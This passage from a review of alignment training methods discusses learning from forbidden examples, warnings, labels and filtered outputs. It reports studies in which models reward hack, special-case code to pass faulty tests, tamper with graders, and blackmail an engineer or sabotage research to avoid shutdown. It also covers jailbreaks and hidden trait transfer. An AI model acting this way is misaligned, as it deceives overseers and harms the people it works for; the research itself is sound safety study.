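SFT on a special set of safe answers, mixed with general data, worked after three rounds of refinement. On 218 held-out requests, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's safety score was 94.1%. The share of general data affected how often the model refused harmless requests, though increasing it did not always help. These results are a warning about DPO's training measures rather than a fair comparison of the two methods, because two of the DPO attempts used an earlier generation of the model and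 the data differed between methods.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, using the same training sets in Hausa, a West African language. Adding DPO reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 11%, while the model still refused every harmful one. But the refusals became less fluent. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of them were of medium or high quality, depending on the training set, whereas after DPO about 95% were of low quality. The study attributes this to DPO's purely relative loss, which does not reward the model for writing good Hausa.

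The choice of permitted examples can matter as much as adding forbidden ones. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compared two methods that used only permitted examples, on the same set of prompts. One taught a model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with a fixed sentence about safety. The other trained the model on refusals it had written itself, including its reasoning. The average rate of harmful replies was 11.5% with the first method and 4.5% with the second. Comparing carefully written forbidden examples with poor permitted ones would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the forbidden examples.

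*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that adding 8,000 harmful requests to training on harmless questions did not make a model that searches the web any safer. However, the training on harmless questions already carried information about what to avoid, because it included a penalty based on a direction in the model's internal representations associated with harmful searches. When the researchers used 32,000 harmful requests and only the penalty, the model avoided harmful searches by giving up the task. It either stopped searching or sent the literal word "query" as its search.

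### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Inspired by the success of negative-only training in mathematics, Cheng (2026) argues more broadly in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that developers should concentrate on teaching models what people reject. The title refers to improving something by removing what is bad.

Trainers usually ask people which of two replies is better. Cheng argues that the answer depends on accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities, whose importance varies with the situation. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of this, so a model learns superficial signs of quality, such as agreeing with the user. According to Cheng, prohibitions are discrete, independent of each other, checkable and stable across contexts. Each new prohibition removes some replies and never readmits any. With enough prohibitions, almost any remaining reply should be acceptable,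 since pretraining has already taught the model to write well.

Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which a single counterexample refutes a general claim that no number of confirming cases can prove. This fits the voucher example, where one forbidden voucher rules out every ceiling above its amount. But permitted examples can refute claims too. A single good reply that explains how to apply for a refund refutes the rule that the assistant must never mention refunds. As in Gold's game and its reverse, either kind of example alone can fail to rule out a wrong rule.

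The premise that errors are discrete and stable holds better for some rules than for others. It is usually clear whether a reply promises a refund, but offering a $100 airline certificate is right for one customer and forbidden for another. Rules also interact, so an assistant that must not promise refunds and must not mislead customers about their rights has to follow both rules in the same sentence.

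A bigger problem is that a company can list its prohibitions but not all the outputs that would violate them. "You'll see the money back on your card by Friday" is one of countless ways to promise a refund. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) tested this problem with harmful requests. Training a model to forget listed harmful examples reduced the success of those requests to nearly zero, but jailbreaks still succeeded much more often than against the study's own method, which makes the model forget everything outside a chosen set of abilities. That method is safer against attacks because it specifies what the model may do, but the model also loses harmless abilities that nobody thought to include.

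The claim that the remaining replies will be acceptable is also wrong, because an empty reply violates none of these prohibitions. The search model that stopped searching is a similar case. Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone need positive training, and recommends prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. Even there, training against forbidden outputs affects other outputs too. The DPO experiments showed that making one output less likely can make another that is just as bad more likely.

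Mathematics is odd support for the argument because a problem usually has one right final answer and endless wrong ones, which makes its errors harder to list than its correct answers. Training only on negative examples worked in mathematics because the models were already good at it. The same training failed on the puzzles, even though every error there was just as discrete and checkable.

### From wrong answers to forbidden conduct

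Competence at a task helps a model avoid wrong answers but may encourage forbidden ones. When a penalty makes a wrong solution to a mathematics problem less likely, a model that is good at mathematics shifts much of the lost probability to the right solution. But a refund promise may be an excellent answer by every standard except the retailer's rule. If a penalty makes one such promise to the customer with the smashed parcel less likely, the model may make the same promise in other words, since that is what a considerate person would say.

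The few hundred wrong answers in the Likra experiment seem to have brought out knowledge the model already had. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about why bomb-making instructions are dangerous, so a few examples may be enough to get a model to refuse to give them. Pretraining did not cover the retailer's own rule, so the model has to learn it from the examples or a written policy.

In another respect, prohibitions should be easier to learn than mathematics, because the model doesn't have to find the one right answer. Almost any reply that doesn't promise a refund will do. Violations are also usually rare, which changes which examples are most informative. On the logic puzzles, correct answers were rare and training on them taught the model the most, while each of the many wrong answers taught it little. But if a support model promises a refund in 1% of its replies, the eight promises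 among 800 sampled replies show what has to change, and imitating the other 792 mostly teaches the model to repeat their wording. This suggests penalties are more useful for rare violations than the puzzle results imply, provided that other training keeps the model able to do its job.

The usual measure of success is also the wrong one for a prohibition. In mathematics, a model gets full credit under Pass@256 if one attempt out of 256 is correct, so varied answers are an advantage. A retailer has to count a failure if even one reply out of many contains a promise. If the chance of a promise is *p* per reply, the chance of at least one in *k* independent replies is

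$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of containing a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 replies is 63%. Negative-only training preserved variety in the mathematics experiments, but that variety might include rare violations, which neither Pass@1 nor Pass@256 would reveal.

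## Forbidden text shown with a warning or a label

Companies often keep examples of forbidden replies that are labeled as forbidden, a format none of these experiments used. The retailer's manual for new clerks, for instance, has a page headed "Never write this". It shows a message that begins "Good news, your refund is approved!" and explains why only billing may decide that. A clerk who reads the page learns not to send such messages. The retailer could add the manual to its training text without pairing replies or using a loss that penalizes promising a refund.

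### Why the model still imitates the passage

Unless the developer excludes some tokens, the cross-entropy loss covers the whole training text, including the promise. If an example answers the prompt *x* with a warning *w* and then the promise *y*, its loss is

$$-\log P_\theta(w \mid x) \;-\; \log P_\theta(y \mid x, w)$$

The loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to the warning and to the promise that follows it, whatever the warning means. A model that fully understands "Never write this" can predict especially well that something forbidden comes next.

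The harm depends on what the model writes when a customer sends a message. The chance of a promise is then

$$P(y \mid x) = P(w \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, w) + P(\text{no } w \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, \text{no } w)$$

Suppose that before this training, the assistant promises a refund in 5% of its replies to distressed customers. Afterwards, it opens 10% of these replies with the warning and promises a refund in 90% of those. Even if it promises a refund in only 2% of the other replies, the total rises to 10.8%. The model has learned to make fewer promises without the warning, but it makes more overall because it has also learned to write the warning. The rate without the warning could rise too, since training on a promise in one context affects similar contexts.

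A developer can avoid direct imitation by leaving the promise's tokens out of the loss, a technique called loss masking. Rathi and Radford (2026) used it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to keep models from learning medicine. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. With the retailer's manual, the model would learn to produce the explanation but not the promise. Rathi and Radford note that a model may still form some internal representation of masked text. This was a drawback for their purpose, but it might help a model recognize a forbidden promise.

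### Insecure code marked "do not use"

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested warnings by training versions of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on clean code mixed with other material. For one version, that material was insecure code presented as correct, and for another it was insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Two more versions were given prose instead, either explanations of security flaws or passing references to them in stories and news. Enkhbayar then gave the models ordinary programming requests, such as database queries, and counted the outputs that contained insecure code.

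| Training material | Insecure outputs | Equivalent out of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 16.7% | 5 |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% | 25 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 23 |
| Explanations of flaws, no code | 33.3% | 10 |
| Passing references | 23.3% | 7 |
| Extra clean code | 10.0% | 3 |

Enkhbayar doesn't state how many outputs the rates are based on, but all six are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 per version. With so few, the warned model's true rate could be from about 59% to 88%. The experiment therefore shows that training on warned code greatly increased insecure code, but it doesn't rule out that the warnings had some effect. The differences between the untrained model and the versions trained on prose or extra clean code could easily be due to chance.

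Every output of the warned model contained the warning (*w* in the formula above), followed by insecure code about three quarters of the time. The model may have learned accurately that "DO NOT USE" goes with insecure code, but it was never trained to leave both out. A programmer who receives such an output at least sees the warning, but that is little use to someone who asked for working code.

Enkhbayar also looked for the cause inside a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. A feature associated with code execution was about as active when the model wrote insecure code with a warning as without one, and much less active when it wrote safe code. Enkhbayar concludes that the model fails to separate describing a flaw from committing it. This is weaker evidence than it appears. The model was writing insecure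 code in both cases, so a feature that tracks code should be active in both, even if other features represent the warning.

Models can follow a "do not" instruction in a prompt. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 phrases with one word while forbidding the natural choice, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when it would otherwise have chosen the forbidden word less than 20% of the time, and in 44% when it would have chosen it at least 80% of the time. The instruction usually made the forbidden word less likely, but made it more likely in 27% of the prompts where the model used the forbidden word.

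These phrases are extreme examples of tempting prompts, since most have only one good one-word answer. The model could still follow the prohibition to some extent, obeying it more than half the time on the hardest phrases. Training on a text that contains a warning doesn't use this ability, because the loss rewards the model for predicting the text, not for following the warning.

### Documents that describe what a model does

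Most pages of a manual discuss forbidden behavior without giving an example of it. Hu, Wright and colleagues studied this kind of text in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means gaming a score instead of doing the task it was meant to measure. They had one model write two large sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as following the user's intent and never reward hacking. Neither set demonstrated reward hacking, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often.

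They then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and gave them tasks that invited reward hacking, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. In one of the most capable models, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell to 2.9%. Two other models each departed from this pattern on one of the two sets.

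Documents that mention a forbidden behavior can therefore make a model do it more or less often, depending partly on what they claim about the model. A manual that describes refund promises as a common mistake among support assistants might encourage the model to make such promises, while one that describes the retailer's assistant as always leaving refunds to billing might discourage it. The second manual is closer to a good example than to a warning.

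The effects were modest for the amount of text, 150 million tokens in the first set and 92 million in the second, and later training weakened them further. After training on the first set, the Haiku model tried to tamper with the code that graded its answers in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without the documents. More realistic training in helpful and harmless behavior removed these attempts, but small differences in reward hacking remained. As a side effect, even the set that described Claude as never reward hacking made the larger model reason about its reward more often, in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%, apparently because some of those documents explained that following the user's intent was the best way to earn reward.

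### Penalized text that resurfaces

Penalizing a forbidden text in the loss may also teach it to the model, though a penalty seems safer than a warning. The model may have to memorize a particular text to make it unlikely, and further training could then lead the model to produce it.

A 2023 experiment tested this on Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, using made-up passwords of 16 tokens, each chosen from 26 possibilities. The model first learned to write random passwords after the word "regular". It was then trained with DPO, using random passwords as the preferred outputs and 2,560 fixed passwords as the rejected ones. Each rejected password appeared 60 times so that the model could learn to avoid it specifically.

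In the last phase, the model learned to write 95% of the rejected passwords after the word "reverse", while the DPO training continued. It was never trained to write the other 5%, but after "reverse" the average probability of each token in those passwords peaked at 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. The result held over eight runs.

The practical risk from this model is negligible. A gain of 13% on each of 16 tokens makes a whole password about seven times as likely as a random guess, but a random guess has less than one chance in $10^{22}$ of being right. The effect also required freezing half of the network, disappeared when the held-back passwords made up a quarter or more of the total, and occurred only in some models. It still shows that penalizing text can store it in the model while suppressing it, and that rewarding some penalized texts in a new context can make others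 more likely there. The retailer can lower this risk by removing customers' names and card numbers from the bad replies it penalizes.

### Labels on both good and bad text

Conditional training also keeps the ordinary loss and includes forbidden text, but it labels good text as well. Each sentence gets a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, based on an automatic score, and the model learns to predict the tagged text. To use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" tag.

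The loss on text after a "good" tag is the same as in positive-only training. The bad text can help only through parameters that both tags share. In the earlier example of the customer with the smashed parcel, imitating the permitted reply A raised the probability of the near miss C from 0.30 to 0.33. Suppose training also imitates C, but after a "bad" tag. The effect on replies after a "good" tag depends on how the model relates the two contexts:

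| How the model treats the tags | A after "good" | C after "good" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores them (cross-tag overlap 1 times the original) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Treats them as unrelated (0 times) | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Treats them partly as opposites (−0.5 times) | 0.38 | 0.28 |

If the model ignores the tags, it imitates the promise. If it treats the two contexts as unrelated, the bad text doesn't affect what it writes after "good". The bad text makes C less likely after "good" only if the model treats the tags as opposites to some extent, so that learning to write C after "bad" teaches it not to write C after "good".

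Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether real models benefit. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information, or follow Python's standard style rules. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. Conditional training generally preserved the models' other abilities, although the models did less well on a test of writing working code.

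They also tried filtering, a form of positive-only training that drops documents with low scores. It was the best method for Python style and came first or second on every task. But on personal information and Python style, it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how closely the model's predictions matched those of a much larger one. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but reduced the other two problems only slightly. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke violations, the unlikelihood model was the most resistant on toxicity and the least resistant on personal information. With every method, violations became more frequent as the search went on.

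The labels worked better when they were present from the start. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. These models were tiny by current standards. The same scorer also labeled the training text and rated the results, so the models may partly have learned to get low scores from it.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on data in which harmful web text carried a special warning tag. They inserted the tag at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never put it in safe text. They also had another model rewrite harmful passages as educational material, and added refusals of harmful requests and articles explaining why such requests are wrong. The trained model associates the tag with harmful text, so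 the tag's probability can be used to detect danger as the model writes. At each step, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

After pretraining, each version went through safety training and then brief training on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterward.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
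|---|---:|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten as educational material | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| Complete method, including the tag | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text produced a slightly worse model than training without filtering. Much of the later improvement came without any tags, from material that discusses harmful subjects and shows how to respond to them. When Maini and colleagues pretrained a model normally and introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that the tag has to be introduced early. But the model for which only about 8% succeeded also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, which had already reduced the rate to 20%, so the timing of the tag explains only part of the difference.

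### Requesting the bad behavior during training

Another kind of label is a request for the forbidden behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues addressed training data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. Each training prompt included an added instruction to cheat, such as a request for code that passes the visible test but fails on all other inputs, and they removed this instruction when they tested the model.

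The model learned to cheat when trained without the added instruction, but cheated less and solved more problems properly when trained with it. With two of the four instructions tested, the model even solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model still learned how to format code and follow instructions from these examples. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

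One likely reason is that imitation raises an output's score by one minus its probability. If a prompt asks for cheating and the model already cheats 90% of the time under that prompt, a training step on cheating raises its score by only 0.1. Under an ordinary prompt where the model cheats 5% of the time, the same step would raise it by 0.95. The model therefore learns little from a bad output when the prompt already makes that output likely.

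Consistent with this, instructions that were better at drawing out the bad behavior before training also tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. In a fifth test, with the Qwen model, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, so this measure could not predict which would work. Small differences in wording also mattered. When the data taught a model to agree with users' mathematics, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to draw out harmful behavior, possibly because the models refuse. The best of ten rephrasings was "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

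The main weakness of this approach for prohibitions is that the model can still produce the forbidden behavior. A companion paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code, which can cause broader misbehavior, under a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. The models behaved well with no special prompt or with one that asked for a helpful, honest assistant. They misbehaved again when the prompt was "You are evil", and to some degree even when it was "You write secure code". A prohibition has to hold however the prompt is worded, but a retailer that trained its assistant this way would be relying on customers not to write anything resembling the training instruction. Recontextualization, a related method, changes the prompts attached to replies the model wrote itself.

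### Toxic text in pretraining

Pretraining text usually contains unlabeled forbidden material, and developers have to decide whether to remove it. Removing this material makes a model less likely to imitate it but may also make the model worse at recognizing it.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed the 40% of documents in a large collection that a classifier rated most toxic. Toxic output fell by 31%, while accuracy at recognizing toxic text fell by only 2.7%. When they removed the least toxic 8% of another collection, recognition improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 16%.

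The loss of recognition is real but small, partly because each model was trained on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text before the test, which gave the filtered models a chance to catch up. The strict filter also left less text of every kind, which may explain some of the loss. But more data can't explain the improvement after removing the least toxic documents, because that model had less.

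Toxic text may matter more for later training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum with much abusive content. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, for models pretrained with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text.

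| Later treatment | Toxigen: 0% | 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: 0% | 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment then left it less toxic than the model with clean pretraining. The benefit was small for SFT, which imitates good answers, and large for DPO, which contrasts better answers with worse ones. DPO therefore made much more use of what the model knew about toxicity, even though its data was a general preference dataset. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to how the model represents toxicity. If toxic text is rare in pretraining, the model may represent toxicity with features it also uses for other subjects,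 so suppressing it disturbs those subjects too.

With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% toxic text and rose beyond that. Jailbreaks succeeded against the strongly steered models 38.5% of the time when the training data included 4chan text and 46% of the time when it didn't, but with 200 prompts this difference could be chance.

Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical knowledge. Models pretrained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than models pretrained with those tokens. The difference may come from the tasks. Medical questions stand out by their subject, so a model might refuse them just because they are unfamiliar. Toxic and harmless remarks often share a subject and much of their wording, so a model needs to know what makes a remark toxic. Refund promises are more like toxic remarks in this respect. Filtering also can't remove the ability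 to make them, because they use ordinary words that the assistant needs for permitted replies.

### What makes a label useful

The methods differ in what comes before the forbidden text in training and what comes before the model's reply in use.

| Method | Before or within forbidden text | When the model is used |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning | "DO NOT USE" | The model may write the warning itself |
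| Conditional training | "Bad" tag | The developer supplies a "good" tag |
| Safety pretraining | Warning tag | Software avoids text likely to lead to the tag |
| Inoculation prompting | Request for the behavior | The developer omits the request |

A label helps when the developer uses it to change the context in which the model writes. In Enkhbayar's experiment, the model learned to write the warning as part of its answer, and Enkhbayar had no contrasting label to use instead. Inoculation instructions were part of the prompt, which SFT normally leaves out of the loss, so the model didn't learn to write them. During training, the retailer could likewise add "breaks policy" to the prompt for each forbidden reply and "follows policy" to the prompt for each permitted one, then always include "follows policy" when a customer writes.

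The permitted and forbidden replies should also differ mainly in what the label describes. If all the forbidden replies came from another company's chats, the model could learn that "breaks policy" means that company's style. Labeling permitted and forbidden replies to the same customers would make the promise the main difference between them. The model also has to connect the label with that difference, which is more likely if it has seen the label often or already understands it. Korbak et al. and Maini et al. both got better results when they introduced labels during pretraining. A retailer with a few thousand replies can add labels only in fine-tuning, so plain words that the model already understands would be safer than an invented tag.

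## Why filtered good outputs can leave bad behavior in place

The simplest way to use labels is to discard every reply marked "breaks policy" and train the model on the rest. RAFT does this with incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and it worked about as well as methods that also penalize them. But a filter checks only whether a reply breaks the rule. SFT then raises the probability of every token in the replies that passed, so the model also learns the reasoning before the decision and small statistical patterns from the model that wrote them. If these are linked to the forbidden behavior, training on filtered replies can leave it in place or make it more common.

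### Ten thousand transcripts without a violation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, the model is working as an autonomous agent when it reads that the company is about to shut it down and finds emails about the responsible engineer's affair. It can blackmail him or accept the decision. Two other tests let it sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

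Anthropic first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and had a model act in them. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and Anthropic fine-tuned Sonnet 4 to imitate them. Since every prompt invited a violation, an ideal learner would have taken the transcripts as strong evidence that such violations were forbidden. But the rate of misaligned conduct fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the model that Anthropic used to score replies in its ordinary training was even less effective.

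The researchers then gave the model an extra instruction while it wrote its responses, and deleted that instruction before training. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They again kept only transcripts without a violation. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%.

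In a third kind of data, the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses that need no human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, suggests faster ways to get approval, and explains who should take part in the decision. Training on 3 million tokens of such advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios.

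| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned conduct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Tempting scenarios, no added instruction | 30 million | 15% |
| Tempting scenarios, best instruction | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Tempting scenarios, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

Training on the advice also produced better conduct than either size of the tempting-scenario data on a broader automated assessment. This result matters more than the tie on the original tests, because those tests closely resembled the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies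 of a test can hide a problem without solving it.

Why did 10,000 good transcripts achieve so little? Part of the answer may be that the model would have written most of them anyway. Suppose that it gave in to 22% of the training scenarios too. It then already gave 78% of its probability to transcripts that would pass the filter. Removing all the violations and changing nothing else would lower its loss on a whole transcript by

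$$-\log 0.78 \approx 0.25$$

The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so this is a tiny part of what training could gain by fitting them better. Training mostly pushed the model to match their vocabulary, layout and plans. RAFT started with models that failed most of the mathematics tests, so its filter probably changed the data much more, and it repeated the cycle with each improved model.

### Reasons or better replies

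Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrations of good behavior are not enough and that a model has to learn why the behavior makes sense. They mean the explanation the model gives in its visible reply, since they had switched off its separate thinking mode. Two of their sample transcripts show the difference. Without an added instruction, the assistant refuses to sabotage a rival system but writes mostly about its own goals and the rival's failings. With the instruction, it points out that altering performance data would falsify records and looks for proper channels for contesting an unfair comparison.

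However, the instruction asked for openness, respect for rules and deference to people as well as reasons, so it probably also changed what the assistant did in place of the forbidden act. The experiment with the advice data has the same problem. In its last step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the rate of misaligned conduct was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Yet the unrevised replies were also written under an instruction to follow the constitution, and they presumably gave reasons too.

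The gain is therefore unlikely to come from including just any reasons. The rewriting may have supplied better reasons, better advice or both. One could separate these by training a second model on the finished replies with the explanations removed and the advice kept, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test. In another experiment, they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which demonstrated the tested situations. The stories narrate the reasons for a character's choices, but the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

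Anthropic tested its own models here, using data those models had written and mostly its own assessments. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers may get different results, and that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models.

Researchers at OpenAI found similar generalization in their own models. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and business, and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this one did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations and significantly worse on three. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations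 unrelated to health.

This supports the use of demanding cases, but it doesn't settle the question about reasons. The criteria for each conversation described both good conduct and failures to avoid, so the training was not positive-only. Jagadeesh and colleagues also had no comparison model trained on replies that merely complied.

The retailer should look at how a reply avoids a promise. A reply to the customer with the smashed parcel passes the filter if it changes the subject, and also if it explains that billing has to see the order before anyone can confirm a refund. The second reply is more useful for training because it includes a reason the model could apply when another customer asks for a promise in a different way.

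### Honest code written under a prompt to cheat

Adding an instruction, filtering the outputs and then removing the instruction can also do harm. A 2025 experiment did this with an instruction to cheat. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might give 10 as the largest of three numbers when one of them is 30. Code can pass this test only by returning the wrong answer for that input. When instructed to pass the tests even if this required a special case for the wrong one, the model cheated in 28% of its solutions.

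The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and selected honest ones. They used a judge model to remove remaining cheats, then checked by hand and caught two or three more. This left 146 honest solutions. GPT-4o-mini cheated less than before on new problems of the same kind when they fine-tuned it on these solutions with the instruction still in the prompt. It cheated more when they deleted the instruction from the training prompts.

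The model wrote out its reasoning before each solution, and the filter did not check that reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one solution, it planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy a faulty test, but then wrote a correct function.

Training on such text can make the model think about the tests more often, but it can also teach the model to write honest code after doing so. The table illustrates these opposing effects with invented numbers for one model that rarely cheats and another that often does.

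| Model | Thinks about passing the tests | Cheats after such thoughts | Cheats otherwise | Total cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rarely cheats, before | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Rarely cheats, after | 50% | 20% | 1% | 10.5% |
| Often cheats, before | 80% | 60% | 2% | 48.4% |
| Often cheats, after | 50% | 30% | 1% | 15.5% |

Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less after this training. Even so, all three models cheated more than they did after training that kept the instruction.

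One reader discussing the results online suggested that the filter had favored problems that were hard to cheat on, where talking about the tests was the closest a solution could come to cheating. Sampling ten solutions to each problem reduces this bias but doesn't rule it out. Other readers found the result unsurprising, because developers already use this procedure deliberately to build an instruction into a model. It is still surprising that the effect persisted after the filter removed every cheat.

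In the original account, training on honest solutions without the instruction to cheat led to nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest solutions with it. Another reader called this a weak comparison because keeping the instruction teaches a model to cheat when asked, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

Nobody had trained a model on the code alone, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Several readers expected the effect to disappear mostly or entirely without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed this was worth testing. Until someone does, the reasoning is the likely but unproven cause. The evidence is also limited to a single programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

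The two experiments with added instructions differ in many ways, but in both, the filter left only acceptable decisions. Claude behaved much better after training on decisions reached under an ethical instruction than after training on decisions reached without one. GPT-4o-mini behaved worse after training on decisions reached under an instruction to cheat. The retailer would run the same risk if it had a model draft replies under the instruction "Do whatever it takes to keep the customer happy" and then deleted every draft that contained a promise. The remaining drafts might still hint that the money is probably safe, or dwell on how much the assistant would like to promise it.

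### Reversing the contrast between prompts

Developers can use this effect by generating outputs under a strict prompt and training on them under a permissive one. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* calls this method recontextualization. The retailer could have its assistant draft replies under the instruction "Never promise a refund", then change the instruction to "Use your own judgment about refunds" before training on those replies.

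Imitation changes a model less when the prompt already makes the output likely. This probably explains why inoculation prompting helps, and why training on compliant replies under a permissive prompt does too. Compliant replies are less likely under the permissive prompt, so the model learns more from them there, which is also where it most needs to learn to comply.

Inoculation prompting usually starts with a fixed set of bad outputs and adds a request for them. Recontextualization has the model write new outputs under better instructions, so fewer of them are bad. It is meant for cases where the training signal sometimes rewards the wrong thing. In experiments, it reduced four kinds of misbehavior: writing for the grading criteria at the expense of quality, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting the program that evaluates the code, and flattering users. In the experiments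 on grading criteria, a general instruction about overfitting worked better than one that described the exact trick, so developers may not need to foresee each loophole.

Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude's misaligned behavior further by training it on well-behaved transcripts preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing.

Recontextualization trains a model on replies that don't match their prompts, which can make the model worse at following instructions. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a detector penalized some of a model's lies. Recontextualization helped when the detector was weak, but ordinary training reduced deception more when it was strong. Recontextualization therefore seems most useful where the filter or reward is unreliable.

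### Preferences hidden in numbers

So far a careful reader could have found something suspicious in the training text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems to have no connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
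2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model, on the remaining answers without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

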